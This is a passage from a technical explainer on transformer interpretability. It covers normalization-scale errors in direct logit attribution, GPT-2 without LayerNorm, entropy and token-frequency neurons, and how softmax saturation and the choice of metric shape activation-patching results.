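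So the 49% does not carry over to attributions of logit differences, which are the usual kind. Baroni and colleagues divide the errors by the direct effects, and both include common shifts. The relative error for differences could therefore be smaller or larger, and they did not measure it. The formula does give the absolute error, which is close to zero for two tokens with nearly equal logits, however the scale changes. For a remaining difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, a 5% change in the scale causes an error of about 0.18.

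An equal shift in all logits can't explain the whole effect of the normalization scale. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before measuring, and still find that changes in the scale restore part of the correct token's logit.

A second limit is that Baroni and colleagues remove a head's output, which is equivalent to replacing it with zeros. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, zeros changed the scale more than the other replacements did, so patching in the head's output from a similar prompt would probably change the scale less and make the error smaller.

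For a direct effect, this error can usually be avoided, because the exact calculation uses only the final residual stream and the component's output, both available from a single ordinary run. Each component takes one subtraction, one normalization and one dot product. Attribution with the scale held fixed is still useful for splitting a logit into contributions, since the exact effects do not sum to it.

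### When a fixed scale gives the right answer

Researchers sometimes want to leave out the normalization scale. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers its logit difference on the IOI task only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads partly replace them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to find the backups by measuring how much more each head's ablation matters once the name movers are gone. This separated the backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

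Holding the normalization scales at their values from the ordinary run raised the score to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance, while the average gain of the other heads fell below zero. In this test, the changes in scale made unrelated heads look more important than they were.

There is also some evidence that a fixed scale gets the direction of large effects right. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that holding the final RMSNorm scale fixed did not change the sign of its main effect, which stayed positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2. However, a correct sign does not imply a correct size, and the sign errors in Pythia-160M concerned individual tokens, not averages.

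Holding the final normalization fixed can misorder heads with similar attributions. Gema and colleagues argue that ignoring the normalization inflates the scores without changing the order of the heads, because it rescales all heads by about the same factor at any one step of text generation. This is right for the division by s, which is the same for every head. But removing different heads changes the scale by different amounts, so the correction (ρ − 1)z′ varies from head to head. The ranking is safe only where the gaps between attributions are larger than the differences between the corrections.

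### Taking normalization out of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues obtained their error-free version of GPT-2 small by fine-tuning the released model until it could work without normalization. They did the same for GPT-2 medium, large and XL (1.5 billion parameters). In each normalization layer, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant, its average over the tokens of a training batch, which removes the layer's only nonlinear step.

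Replacing all the normalization layers at once damaged the models irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced one at a time and trained for a few steps after each replacement. They started with the normalization before each MLP, from the first layer to the last, then replaced the normalization of the inputs to the queries and keys, then that of the inputs to the values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, the replacements took place between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. They averaged the standard deviation over each batch, or kept a running average for the two largest models, and used the value at the time of replacement as the constant.

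Training was still unstable because no single constant suits every position in the text. Baroni and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that penalizes positions whose standard deviation before the final normalization differs from the average. They excluded the first token and the end-of-text token from that average because their standard deviations are unusually high in GPT-2. An earlier procedure without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

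Removing normalization slightly raises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the token that came next. This table shows the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Baroni and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The control had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Rise over control |
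|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

A rise of 0.067 in loss means that the geometric mean probability the model gives the correct token is about 6% lower. All four models without normalization do better on this text than the original GPT-2 models, but only because fine-tuning made them more familiar with it. On the filtered sample of The Pile, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the originals'. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control.

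*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalization layers with fixed maps raised the model's loss by 0.0087 over 5,000 training steps.

Holding the scale fixed can fail badly on rare inputs. On the unfiltered sample of The Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had a mean loss of 130.22, compared with 2.44 for the original model, although the median losses were almost the same (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference in means. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens that do not occur in OpenWebText, such as a form feed after a line break, and the loss on some tokens reached the millions. With a fixed scale, nothing limits the logits when an unfamiliar input makes the norm of the residual stream extremely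 large.

### Overconfidence without normalization

The models without normalization are also overconfident on ordinary text. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predicted probabilities fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the probabilities were less spread out. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034.

Baroni and colleagues report the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The value is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, since an estimate should lie inside its interval. If so, the error rose by a factor of 1.8, not the 18 calculated from the printed value.

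Part of the reason may be that neurons which adjust confidence through the scale no longer have any effect, but Baroni and colleagues think that this alone does not account for the size of the change. Kanavalau and colleagues describe how training pushes any model without a final normalization towards larger logits. In the four-token softmax example, if A is the correct token, doubling all four logits raises its probability from 0.839 to 0.980 and lowers the loss from 0.18 to 0.02. Without a normalization layer to cancel the change, a model can double its logits by making the final residual stream twice as long. Whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, the gradient of the loss therefore pushes the model towards a longer stream.

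Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models from scratch on children's stories and found that the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was removed. They stopped the growth with an auxiliary loss that pulls the scale at every position towards one fixed number. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues compares each position's scale only with the average of the current batch, so the scales become similar but can still all grow together.

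Kanavalau and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2. They gradually changed all the layers from normalization to a fixed rescaling at the same time, rather than replacing them one by one. With every normalization layer removed, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 on OpenWebText, slightly worse than the 2.51 of Baroni and colleagues' version. On the unfiltered Pile, its loss was 2.65, compared with 130.22 for the other version. Keeping only the final normalization gave losses of 2.51 on OpenWebText and 2.53 on the Pile, but holding the scale fixed still causes an error in that model's attributions, because the error arises in the final normalization.

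An exact attribution in a model without normalization describes that altered model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using such a model as a substitute for the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream grows to about 3,600 in the early layers, but it stays between about 300 and 500 in the version without normalization. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Attribution patching, which is a linear estimate, was no more accurate on GPT-2 small without normalization than on the control.

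## How can a neuron that barely touches the logits change the probabilities?

The last layer of GPT-2 contains a few neurons that have almost no direct logit attribution for any token but still change the probabilities. They do this by changing the normalization scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. Researchers call them *entropy neurons* because they mainly change the entropy of the output, H = −Σ p_t log p_t, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out.

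### How an entropy neuron works

Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered and named them in 2024, and showed that artificially raising their activations changes the entropy more than raising those of other neurons. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism, mostly in GPT-2 small.

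They looked for neurons with two properties. The first is a long output vector w (the neuron's column of W_out). Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a long vector probably survives only if it reduces the loss. The second is that the vector favours no token over another. They measured this by the variance, over the vocabulary, of the cosine between w and each token's unembedding vector:

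$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

A neuron's effect on the logits has high variance if it raises "Paris" and lowers "Rome". If the neuron changes every logit by almost the same amount, the variance is near zero and its direct effect on the probabilities is small.

A long vector can leave all 50,257 logits almost unchanged because the unembedding matrix W_U shrinks vectors in some directions to almost nothing. A singular value decomposition of W_U gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755, so there are about a dozen directions in which a vector has almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions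 the *effective null space* of the unembedding and find that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout leads the model to give up a dozen of its 768 dimensions in this way. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was largest for the ten or so smallest. They did not compare the entropy neurons of the two versions.

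The final normalization scale, however, depends on the whole residual stream, including the part in the null space. If s₀ is the scale without the neuron's vector, s the scale with it, and z⁰_t the logit without it, then

$$z_t=\frac{s_0}{s}\,z^0_t$$

for every token t, since the vector adds nothing to any u_t · x. A larger scale therefore shrinks all the logits by the same factor. In the earlier example with four tokens, suppose that the neuron makes the scale 20% larger:

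| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.839 | 4.17 | 0.777 |
| B | 3 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.147 |
| C | 2 | 0.042 | 1.67 | 0.064 |
| D | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.012 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.56 to 0.71. The neuron's direct logit attribution is zero for all four tokens and their differences, but its exact effect is −0.83 on A's logit and −0.33 on the difference between A's and B's logits. Dividing the logits by 1.2 is the same as setting the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes a model's output more random.

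A vector perpendicular to the rest of the stream must be about 66% as long as the rest to raise the scale by 20%, and about 20% as long to raise it by 2%. This is probably why the neurons need such large weights. If the stream already has a large part in the null space, a shorter vector in the same direction as that part is enough.

Lower confidence raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it by more when the model is wrong. In the example, the neuron raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.25 if A is the correct token and lowers it from 5.18 to 4.42 if D is correct.

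### Tests of the mechanism

If entropy neurons work through the scale, freezing it should remove most of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the mean absolute change in the loss, first with the scale recomputed and then with it frozen at its value from the ordinary run. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, freezing the scale left only a small fraction of the full effect. This method tests only how a neuron varies from token to token, so it would miss any constant contribution to the scale.

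Stolfo and colleagues repeated the comparison for all last-layer neurons. Those with the largest share of their output vector in the null space also lost the largest share of their effect when the scale was frozen. They found such neurons in GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The change in scale explained about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the toy example describes the neurons in those two families less well. Stolfo and colleagues think differences in architecture and training may be responsible, but did not investigate them in detail.

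Another test uses the versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without normalization. In GPT-2 medium, they identified the same top three entropy neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) in the original model, in the fine-tuned control and in the version without normalization. They replaced these neurons' activations with their averages on 1,000 sequences from The Pile. In the original model, this lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The control showed a similar but weaker effect. In the model without normalization, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

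With a constant scale, a vector in the null space cannot affect the output, so this result follows from the mechanism. It also depended on the null space persisting through fine-tuning. The null space did persist but shrank slightly in both fine-tuned models, which Baroni and colleagues suggest may be why the neurons were weaker in the control.

Baroni and colleagues also tested how much of the overconfidence of models without normalization these neurons explain. When they ablated the top three in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the version without normalization (about 2.785), but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. GPT-2 XL did not follow the pattern of the smaller models. They write that ablating its top three entropy neurons raised confidence instead of lowering it, but ablation also raised confidence in GPT-2 medium, so they may have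 meant that it lowered confidence in GPT-2 XL.

### Token frequency neurons

Confidence can also change through the logits themselves. When a model has little idea what comes next, a reasonable guess is the overall frequency of each token in its training data, known as the *unigram distribution*. Stolfo and colleagues compared this distribution with the output of Pythia 410M, whose training data is public. They measured the distance between the two by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

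$$D_{KL}(P_{freq}\,\Vert\,P_{model})=\sum_t P_{freq}(t)\log\frac{P_{freq}(t)}{P_{model}(t)}$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. The higher the entropy of the model's output, the closer it tended to be to the unigram distribution.

*Token frequency neurons* raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In the four-token example, let B and D be ten times as common as A and C. A neuron that adds half of each token's log frequency, relative to the average, raises the logits of B and D by 0.58 and lowers those of A and C by the same amount. A's probability falls from 0.839 to 0.667, B's rises from 0.114 to 0.286, and the KL divergence falls from 2.5 to 1.7. Direct logit attribution measures these logit changes correctly, but it assigns the neuron zero attribution for the difference between A and C, even though both tokens lose a fifth of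 their probability.

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, which changed the logits from l to l′. They then restored the part of the logits that lies along the log-frequency vector v:

$$\tilde l=l'+\frac{l\cdot v-l'\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

If most of a neuron's effect on the loss disappears after this correction, the neuron works mainly by shifting the output along v. In Pythia 410M, ablating some of these neurons changed the KL divergence about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. The result was similar in Pythia 1B, but in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

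Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M, a token frequency neuron, moves the output towards the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues had expected the opposite. They conclude that the model on average overpredicts common tokens relative to their frequency, so moving towards the unigram distribution makes them less likely.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a more general account. It locates the unigram distribution in one direction of the residual stream, which is spread over many coordinates and not carried by any single neuron. Adding a vector along this direction moves the output towards the unigram distribution, and subtracting one moves it away. Frequency neurons can do this, but so can attention heads and steering vectors added by a researcher. Neuron 417 is hard to fit into this account, because it moves the output closer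 to the unigram distribution while writing against the log-frequency vector. The two findings are compatible if the model's output can overshoot the unigram distribution, so that moving back along the direction brings it closer.

Outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates of the last layer with unusually extreme values, may be another route to the same result. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that setting them to zero made most of the models studied predict common tokens less often and rare tokens more often. The unembedding vectors of common tokens tend to have larger values in these coordinates, so a large activation there favours common tokens.

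### Confidence when a model repeats a sequence

Repeated sequences are a good test of confidence because the model can often predict the next token with near certainty, yet a sequence that has begun to repeat may still diverge. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100-token passages from C4, each repeated once to make a 200-token sequence. The main text reports 100 sequences and the appendix reports 500. Loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half, where induction heads can copy from the first.

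Activations changed substantially in the second half for four of the six entropy neurons, and entropy neurons changed more than almost any other neurons in the last layer. To measure their effect, Stolfo and colleagues capped each neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half. Capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally makes the model much less confident while it copies. Capping neurons 584 and 2123 raised the entropy slightly, so they have the opposite effect.

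On ordinary text, neuron 2378 slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. In one passage from C4, the model gives "otherapy" a high probability after the token "Mes", but a different token follows. The neuron is active at that position and limits the loss.

The effect was smaller on natural repetition. In 1,000 passages from C4 that contain a repeated run of six tokens, capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, is strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repetition and raises the entropy there. This makes sense because the start of a repetition is weak evidence that the rest will follow. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else.

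Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether induction heads drive these neurons. They forced the three strongest induction heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, to attend only to the first token of the text, as many heads do when inactive. Restricting head 5.1 alone lowered neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Restricting all three brought the activation close to its level in the first half. Disabling other heads in layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

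Replacing head 5.1's output with its average over the second half lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8. This average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. However, adding the average to the first half of the text did not raise the activations much, so the signal is probably not enough alone. Stolfo and colleagues speculate that later components combine it with a second signal from heads that detect repeated tokens.

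Measuring only direct contributions would have led to the wrong conclusion here, as it did for the erased head in GELU-4L. Stolfo and colleagues took the dot product of each earlier component's output with an entropy neuron's input weights, and found that the induction heads often contributed negatively to neurons whose activation they raise. Attention head 11.8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed strongly, which suggests that the induction heads' signal passes through them.

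Token frequency neurons also become more active during repetition. In Pythia 410M, capping neurons 417, 3412 and 87 during a repetition raised the entropy, so these neurons make the model more confident there. In ordinary text, neuron 417 instead raises the entropy of correct predictions. The difference may be because the tokens competing with the copied one during a repetition are mostly common, so suppressing them sharpens the prediction.

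### Entropy neurons in newer models

Later research suggests that entropy neurons need not have a high weight norm. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in models including Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write mostly into the null space and favour no particular token had smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search that requires large weights would miss them. The team therefore selected neurons only by LogitVar and the share of the output vector in the null space. In Phi-1.5, this gave 12 neurons, less than 0.2% of the last layer.

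They then tested whether these neurons restrain copying, as the induction experiments suggest. Their prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the beginning of the sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. When the 12 neurons were set to their average values, Phi-1.5 switched to copying on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given some other answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. Where it had answered from memory, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Llama-3-8B switched to copying on 6.2% of the prompts where it had originally given some other answer.

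Entropy neurons had a larger effect on the source of the answers than about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, compared with 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence from all five models suggests that entropy neurons restrain copying, but few answers change.

Changes in the normalization scale can't explain the changed answers in Llama-3-8B. The models in this experiment always chose the most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number leaves the most probable token the same. The changed answers must therefore come from the part of the neurons' output that lies outside the null space. (In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, the bias adds a constant to each logit that does not shrink with the rest, so a change in scale can occasionally reorder two close tokens.)

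Entropy neurons also appear to survive post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the entropy neurons of base models overlapped heavily with those of their post-trained versions. For the shared neurons, the ratio of the weight norm to the logarithm of LogitVar usually differed between the two versions by less than 1% of its average value of 0.088. This comparison covers only the weights, so post-training could still change when the neurons are active.

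## Why does the same change in a logit move some probabilities far and others hardly at all?

A component that adds 1 to a token's logit can raise the token's probability by more than 22 percentage points on one prompt and by less than a tenth of a point on another. Two properties of the softmax cause this. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so it responds less and less to its logit near either limit. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so a token's probability depends on how the component changes every other token's logit too. Both effects remain even when the logit changes are known exactly.

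### Saturation

Let z be a token's logit and R the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The token's probability is p = e^z / (e^z + R). If only z changes, the slope of the probability is

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=\frac{e^{z}R}{(e^{z}+R)^2}=p(1-p)$$

The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This table shows what happens when a component adds 1 to the first of four logits.

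| Logits | Probability of the first token | Rise predicted from the slope | Actual rise | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.839 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.934 |
| 10, 3, 2, 0 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.9995 |

Adding 1 to a logit can raise the token's probability by at most about 24 percentage points, from 0.378 to 0.622. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example where adding 2 to a logit raises the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

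For large changes, the slope can be badly wrong. Suppose a component contributed 8 of the first token's logit of 10 in the last row. Without it, the logit is 2 and the token's probability falls from 0.9987 to 0.206. The slope predicts a fall of 0.010, which is about 77 times too small. The softmax is nearly flat at the starting point (*saturation*), so a gradient measured there understates the effect of a large change. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that carries a token's unembedding vector backwards through the model to score every component. The method starts from the logit rather than the probability, partly because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model is very confident.

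The *log-odds* of a token do not saturate. They are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of everything else:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=z-\ln R$$

Adding 1 to z adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. In the table's three rows, the log-odds rise from −1.10 to −0.10, from 1.65 to 2.65 and from 6.65 to 7.65. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, ln R is B's logit, so A's log-odds equal A's logit minus B's and are linear in both. With more tokens, a token's log-odds are linear in its own logit only if the other logits stay fixed.

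### Competition between tokens

A component almost never changes just one logit, because the unembedding turns its vector into a change for every token. To see how these changes combine, take the logarithm of the softmax:

$$\ln p_i = z_i-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For small changes dz in the logits, this gives

$$d\ln p_i=dz_i-\sum_k p_k\,dz_k,\qquad dp_i=p_i\Big(dz_i-\sum_k p_k\,dz_k\Big)$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token becomes more probable only if the change in its own logit is greater than this average. When only one logit changes, the average is p_i dz_i and the formula gives the slope p(1 − p).

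Suppose the logits of tokens A to D are 5, 3, 2 and 0, and a component adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The probability-weighted average change in the logits is 0.839 × 1 + 0.114 × 2 = 1.066. A's logit rises by less than this average, so A loses probability even though the component's attribution for A's logit is +1. A's probability falls from 0.839 to 0.720, while B's rises from 0.114 to 0.265. The first-order formula correctly predicts a fall for A, but of only 0.055, less than half the true 0.119.

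The error always has the same sign on the logarithmic scale. For changes Δz of any size, the exact result is

$$\Delta\ln p_i=\Delta z_i-\ln\sum_k p_k\,e^{\Delta z_k}$$

The last term is never smaller than the weighted average of the logit changes, so a first-order estimate of a log-probability is always too high unless every logit changes by the same amount. In the example, the last term is 1.153 and the weighted average is 1.066. Most of the 0.087 gap is *curvature*, the second-order effect that a gradient leaves out. The curvature term is half the weighted variance of the logit changes, or 0.078 here. The errors are therefore largest for components that change the logits of the leading candidates by very different amounts.

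The small-change formula also gives a version of direct logit attribution for log-probabilities. With the normalization scale s held fixed, a component that writes c changes token k's logit by u_k · c / s, so to first order

$$\Delta\ln p_i\approx\frac1s\Big(u_i-\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)\cdot c$$

This is a logit difference with the probability-weighted average of the whole vocabulary in place of the second token. It gives a positive score to a component that only lowers the logits of competing tokens. But if p_i is close to 1, the average is nearly equal to u_i, so all the scores shrink towards zero.

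### An exact formula for large changes

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, found a formula that looks like the first-order one but is exact for changes of any size. It replaces each token's probability with the *logarithmic mean* of its probabilities before and after the change:

$$\ell_k=\frac{p'_k-p_k}{\ln p'_k-\ln p_k}$$

This number always lies between the two probabilities, and it equals p_k if the probability does not change. The exact change in token i's probability is then

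$$\Delta p_i=\ell_i\left(\Delta z_i-\frac{\sum_k \ell_k\,\Delta z_k}{\sum_k \ell_k}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that each token's log-probability is its logit minus a, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token. If a changes by Δa, then Δ ln p_k = Δz_k − Δa, and multiplying by ℓ_k gives Δp_k = ℓ_k(Δz_k − Δa). The changes in probability add up to zero, so Δa must be the average of the logit changes weighted by ℓ_k, which is the fraction in the formula.

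In the worked case the numbers are:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Logarithmic mean | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.839 | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| B | 2 | 0.114 | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| C | 0 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| D | 0 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The average change is now 0.790 × 1 + 0.181 × 2 = 1.153, and A's probability changes by 0.778 × (1 − 1.153) = −0.119, which matches the actual change. The first-order formula fails because it gives B a weight of only 0.114, its starting probability.

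Computing the logarithmic means requires the probabilities from both runs, so the formula cannot predict the result of an intervention that nobody has run. It is useful for dividing a known change among its causes. In this example, it assigns +0.163 to the rise in A's logit and −0.282 to the rise in B's. The contributions add up exactly to the total change, but the way the formula splits that change is a convention. The rise in A's logit adds 0.095 to A's probability if it comes before the rise in B's, and 0.234 if it comes after. The formula's value of 0.163 is close to the average of the two.

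Liang and colleagues use the formula to explain how words in a prompt affect the probability of a fixed response. They run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the words masked, then work backwards through the model using exact finite-change rules, including rules for attention and RMSNorm, instead of derivatives. On 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, masking the words their method ranked highest reduced the response's score faster than masking the words ranked highest by six other methods. This test evaluates the whole method, not the softmax rule alone, and the method ranks input words, not components.

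### What each output measure hides

Researchers who patch or ablate a component must choose a number to summarize how the output changes. The following table shows the effects of six hypothetical components on the logits 5, 3, 2 and 0, where A is the correct answer and B is the main wrong one. The last column gives the KL divergence between the original distribution and the new one.

| What the component does | A's logit | Logit difference, A − B | A's log-probability | A's probability | KL divergence |
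|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A by 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.11 | +0.095 | 0.054 |
| Lowers B by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.07 | +0.065 | 0.039 |
| Raises A and B by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.026 | 0.017 |
| Raises every logit by 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises C by 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.177 | 0.153 |
| Raises A by 1 and B by 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.119 | 0.087 |

A single logit is the least reliable guide. Scoring components by their effect on token A's logit gives credit to one that raises every logit by the same amount, which has no effect on the output, and none to one that helps A by suppressing B. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses suppressive heads for this reason. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the IOI task by restoring components in order of their scores. The probability of the correct name rose above 140%, presumably of its value in the full model, then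 fell as the components that oppose it were restored. They attribute this poor fit partly to the suppression of rival tokens, which raises the correct name's probability without changing its logit, and partly to approximation errors. Their example of a missed mechanism, the negative name movers, fits only partly, because a head that lowers the correct name's own logit gets a negative score, and only a head that lowers the wrong name's logit instead gets a score of zero.

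*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* measures effects on multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change over the four options, so that components that lower the wrong options also count. This average weights all options equally. In the last row of the table, A's logit rises by 1 and the plain average change is 0.75, so the component appears to help A even though A's probability falls.

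The logit difference handles suppression well and leaves out components that do not distinguish between the two answers. In the IOI task, a head that raises the logits of all names affects the model's output but does not help it choose between Mary and John. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it excludes such heads. Because it compares only the two answers, the logit difference also does not measure changes in a third token's logit, as the row for C shows.

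A patch that only damages the model can also raise the logit difference. Researchers usually rescale the difference so that it is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. Suppose the logit for Mary minus the logit for John is −2 on the corrupted prompt and +2 on the clean one. A patch that made all 50,257 logits equal would bring the difference to 0, which counts as recovering half of the behaviour, although Mary's probability would be 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well.

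Log-probability changes in every row of the table where the output changes, but it doesn't distinguish a rise in A's own logit from a fall in a rival's, and it saturates near p = 1. Probability saturates near both 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda show these differences in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in the answer's probability. The log-probability hardly rose after that layer, and the probability flattened out after layer 18. The answer's rank among all tokens changed only around layer 15, where the answer overtook its last competitors.

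Accuracy has the same weakness as rank. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the logit difference measures a patch's success better than the share of flipped predictions does. On IOI, a patch that reduced the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 would remove 86% of it without changing which name the model prefers.

### A head that probability misses

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure affects which heads a search finds. They corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. They then restored one head's output at a time to its value on the original prompt, over 500 prompts. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

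Measuring the logit difference identified both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, but measuring probability identified only 10.7. Mary's probability on the corrupted prompts was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, nearly three quarters of its value, but the threshold for detection was 0.027.

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the second "John", the probability of "Mary" started at 0.13, and they detected both negative name mover heads using probability as the metric. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" started at 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected negative name movers using the logit difference.

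In the first of these tests, the two measures identified the same numbers of name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but each identified only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost all their methods identified all three. For name movers, the choice of corrupted prompt therefore mattered more than the choice of measure.

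Patching effects also tend to be concentrated in fewer places when measured by probability than by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With random noise as the corruption, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference. The softmax curve would produce this concentration, because a patch that brings the answer close to the top moves its probability far more than several patches that each cover part of the distance.

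### Whole distributions and the choice of a rival

The KL divergence compares the full output distributions, so it doesn't require choosing a rival token. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish help from harm. This is useful for testing a circuit, because any departure from the full model counts as an error. By logit difference, a circuit that leaves out the suppressive heads can score higher than the full model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) mentions such circuits, while describing the recovered logit difference as the standard measure in patching. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the KL divergence also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

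*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a further problem with using the KL divergence to find important connections. If one measures only the distance from the corrupted run's output, a patch that pushes the model towards an unrelated output seems important. The paper therefore subtracts the distance to the clean run's output, so that only movement from the corrupted output towards the clean one counts. In its study of how a steering vector changes a model's refusals, this corrected measure gave almost the same results as the logit difference.

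*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly found that the KL divergence and a measure based on a vector inside the model gave nearly the same heads and neurons for following instructions. The choice of measure thus seems to matter most when the answer's probability is close to 0 or 1, or when heads work against each other.

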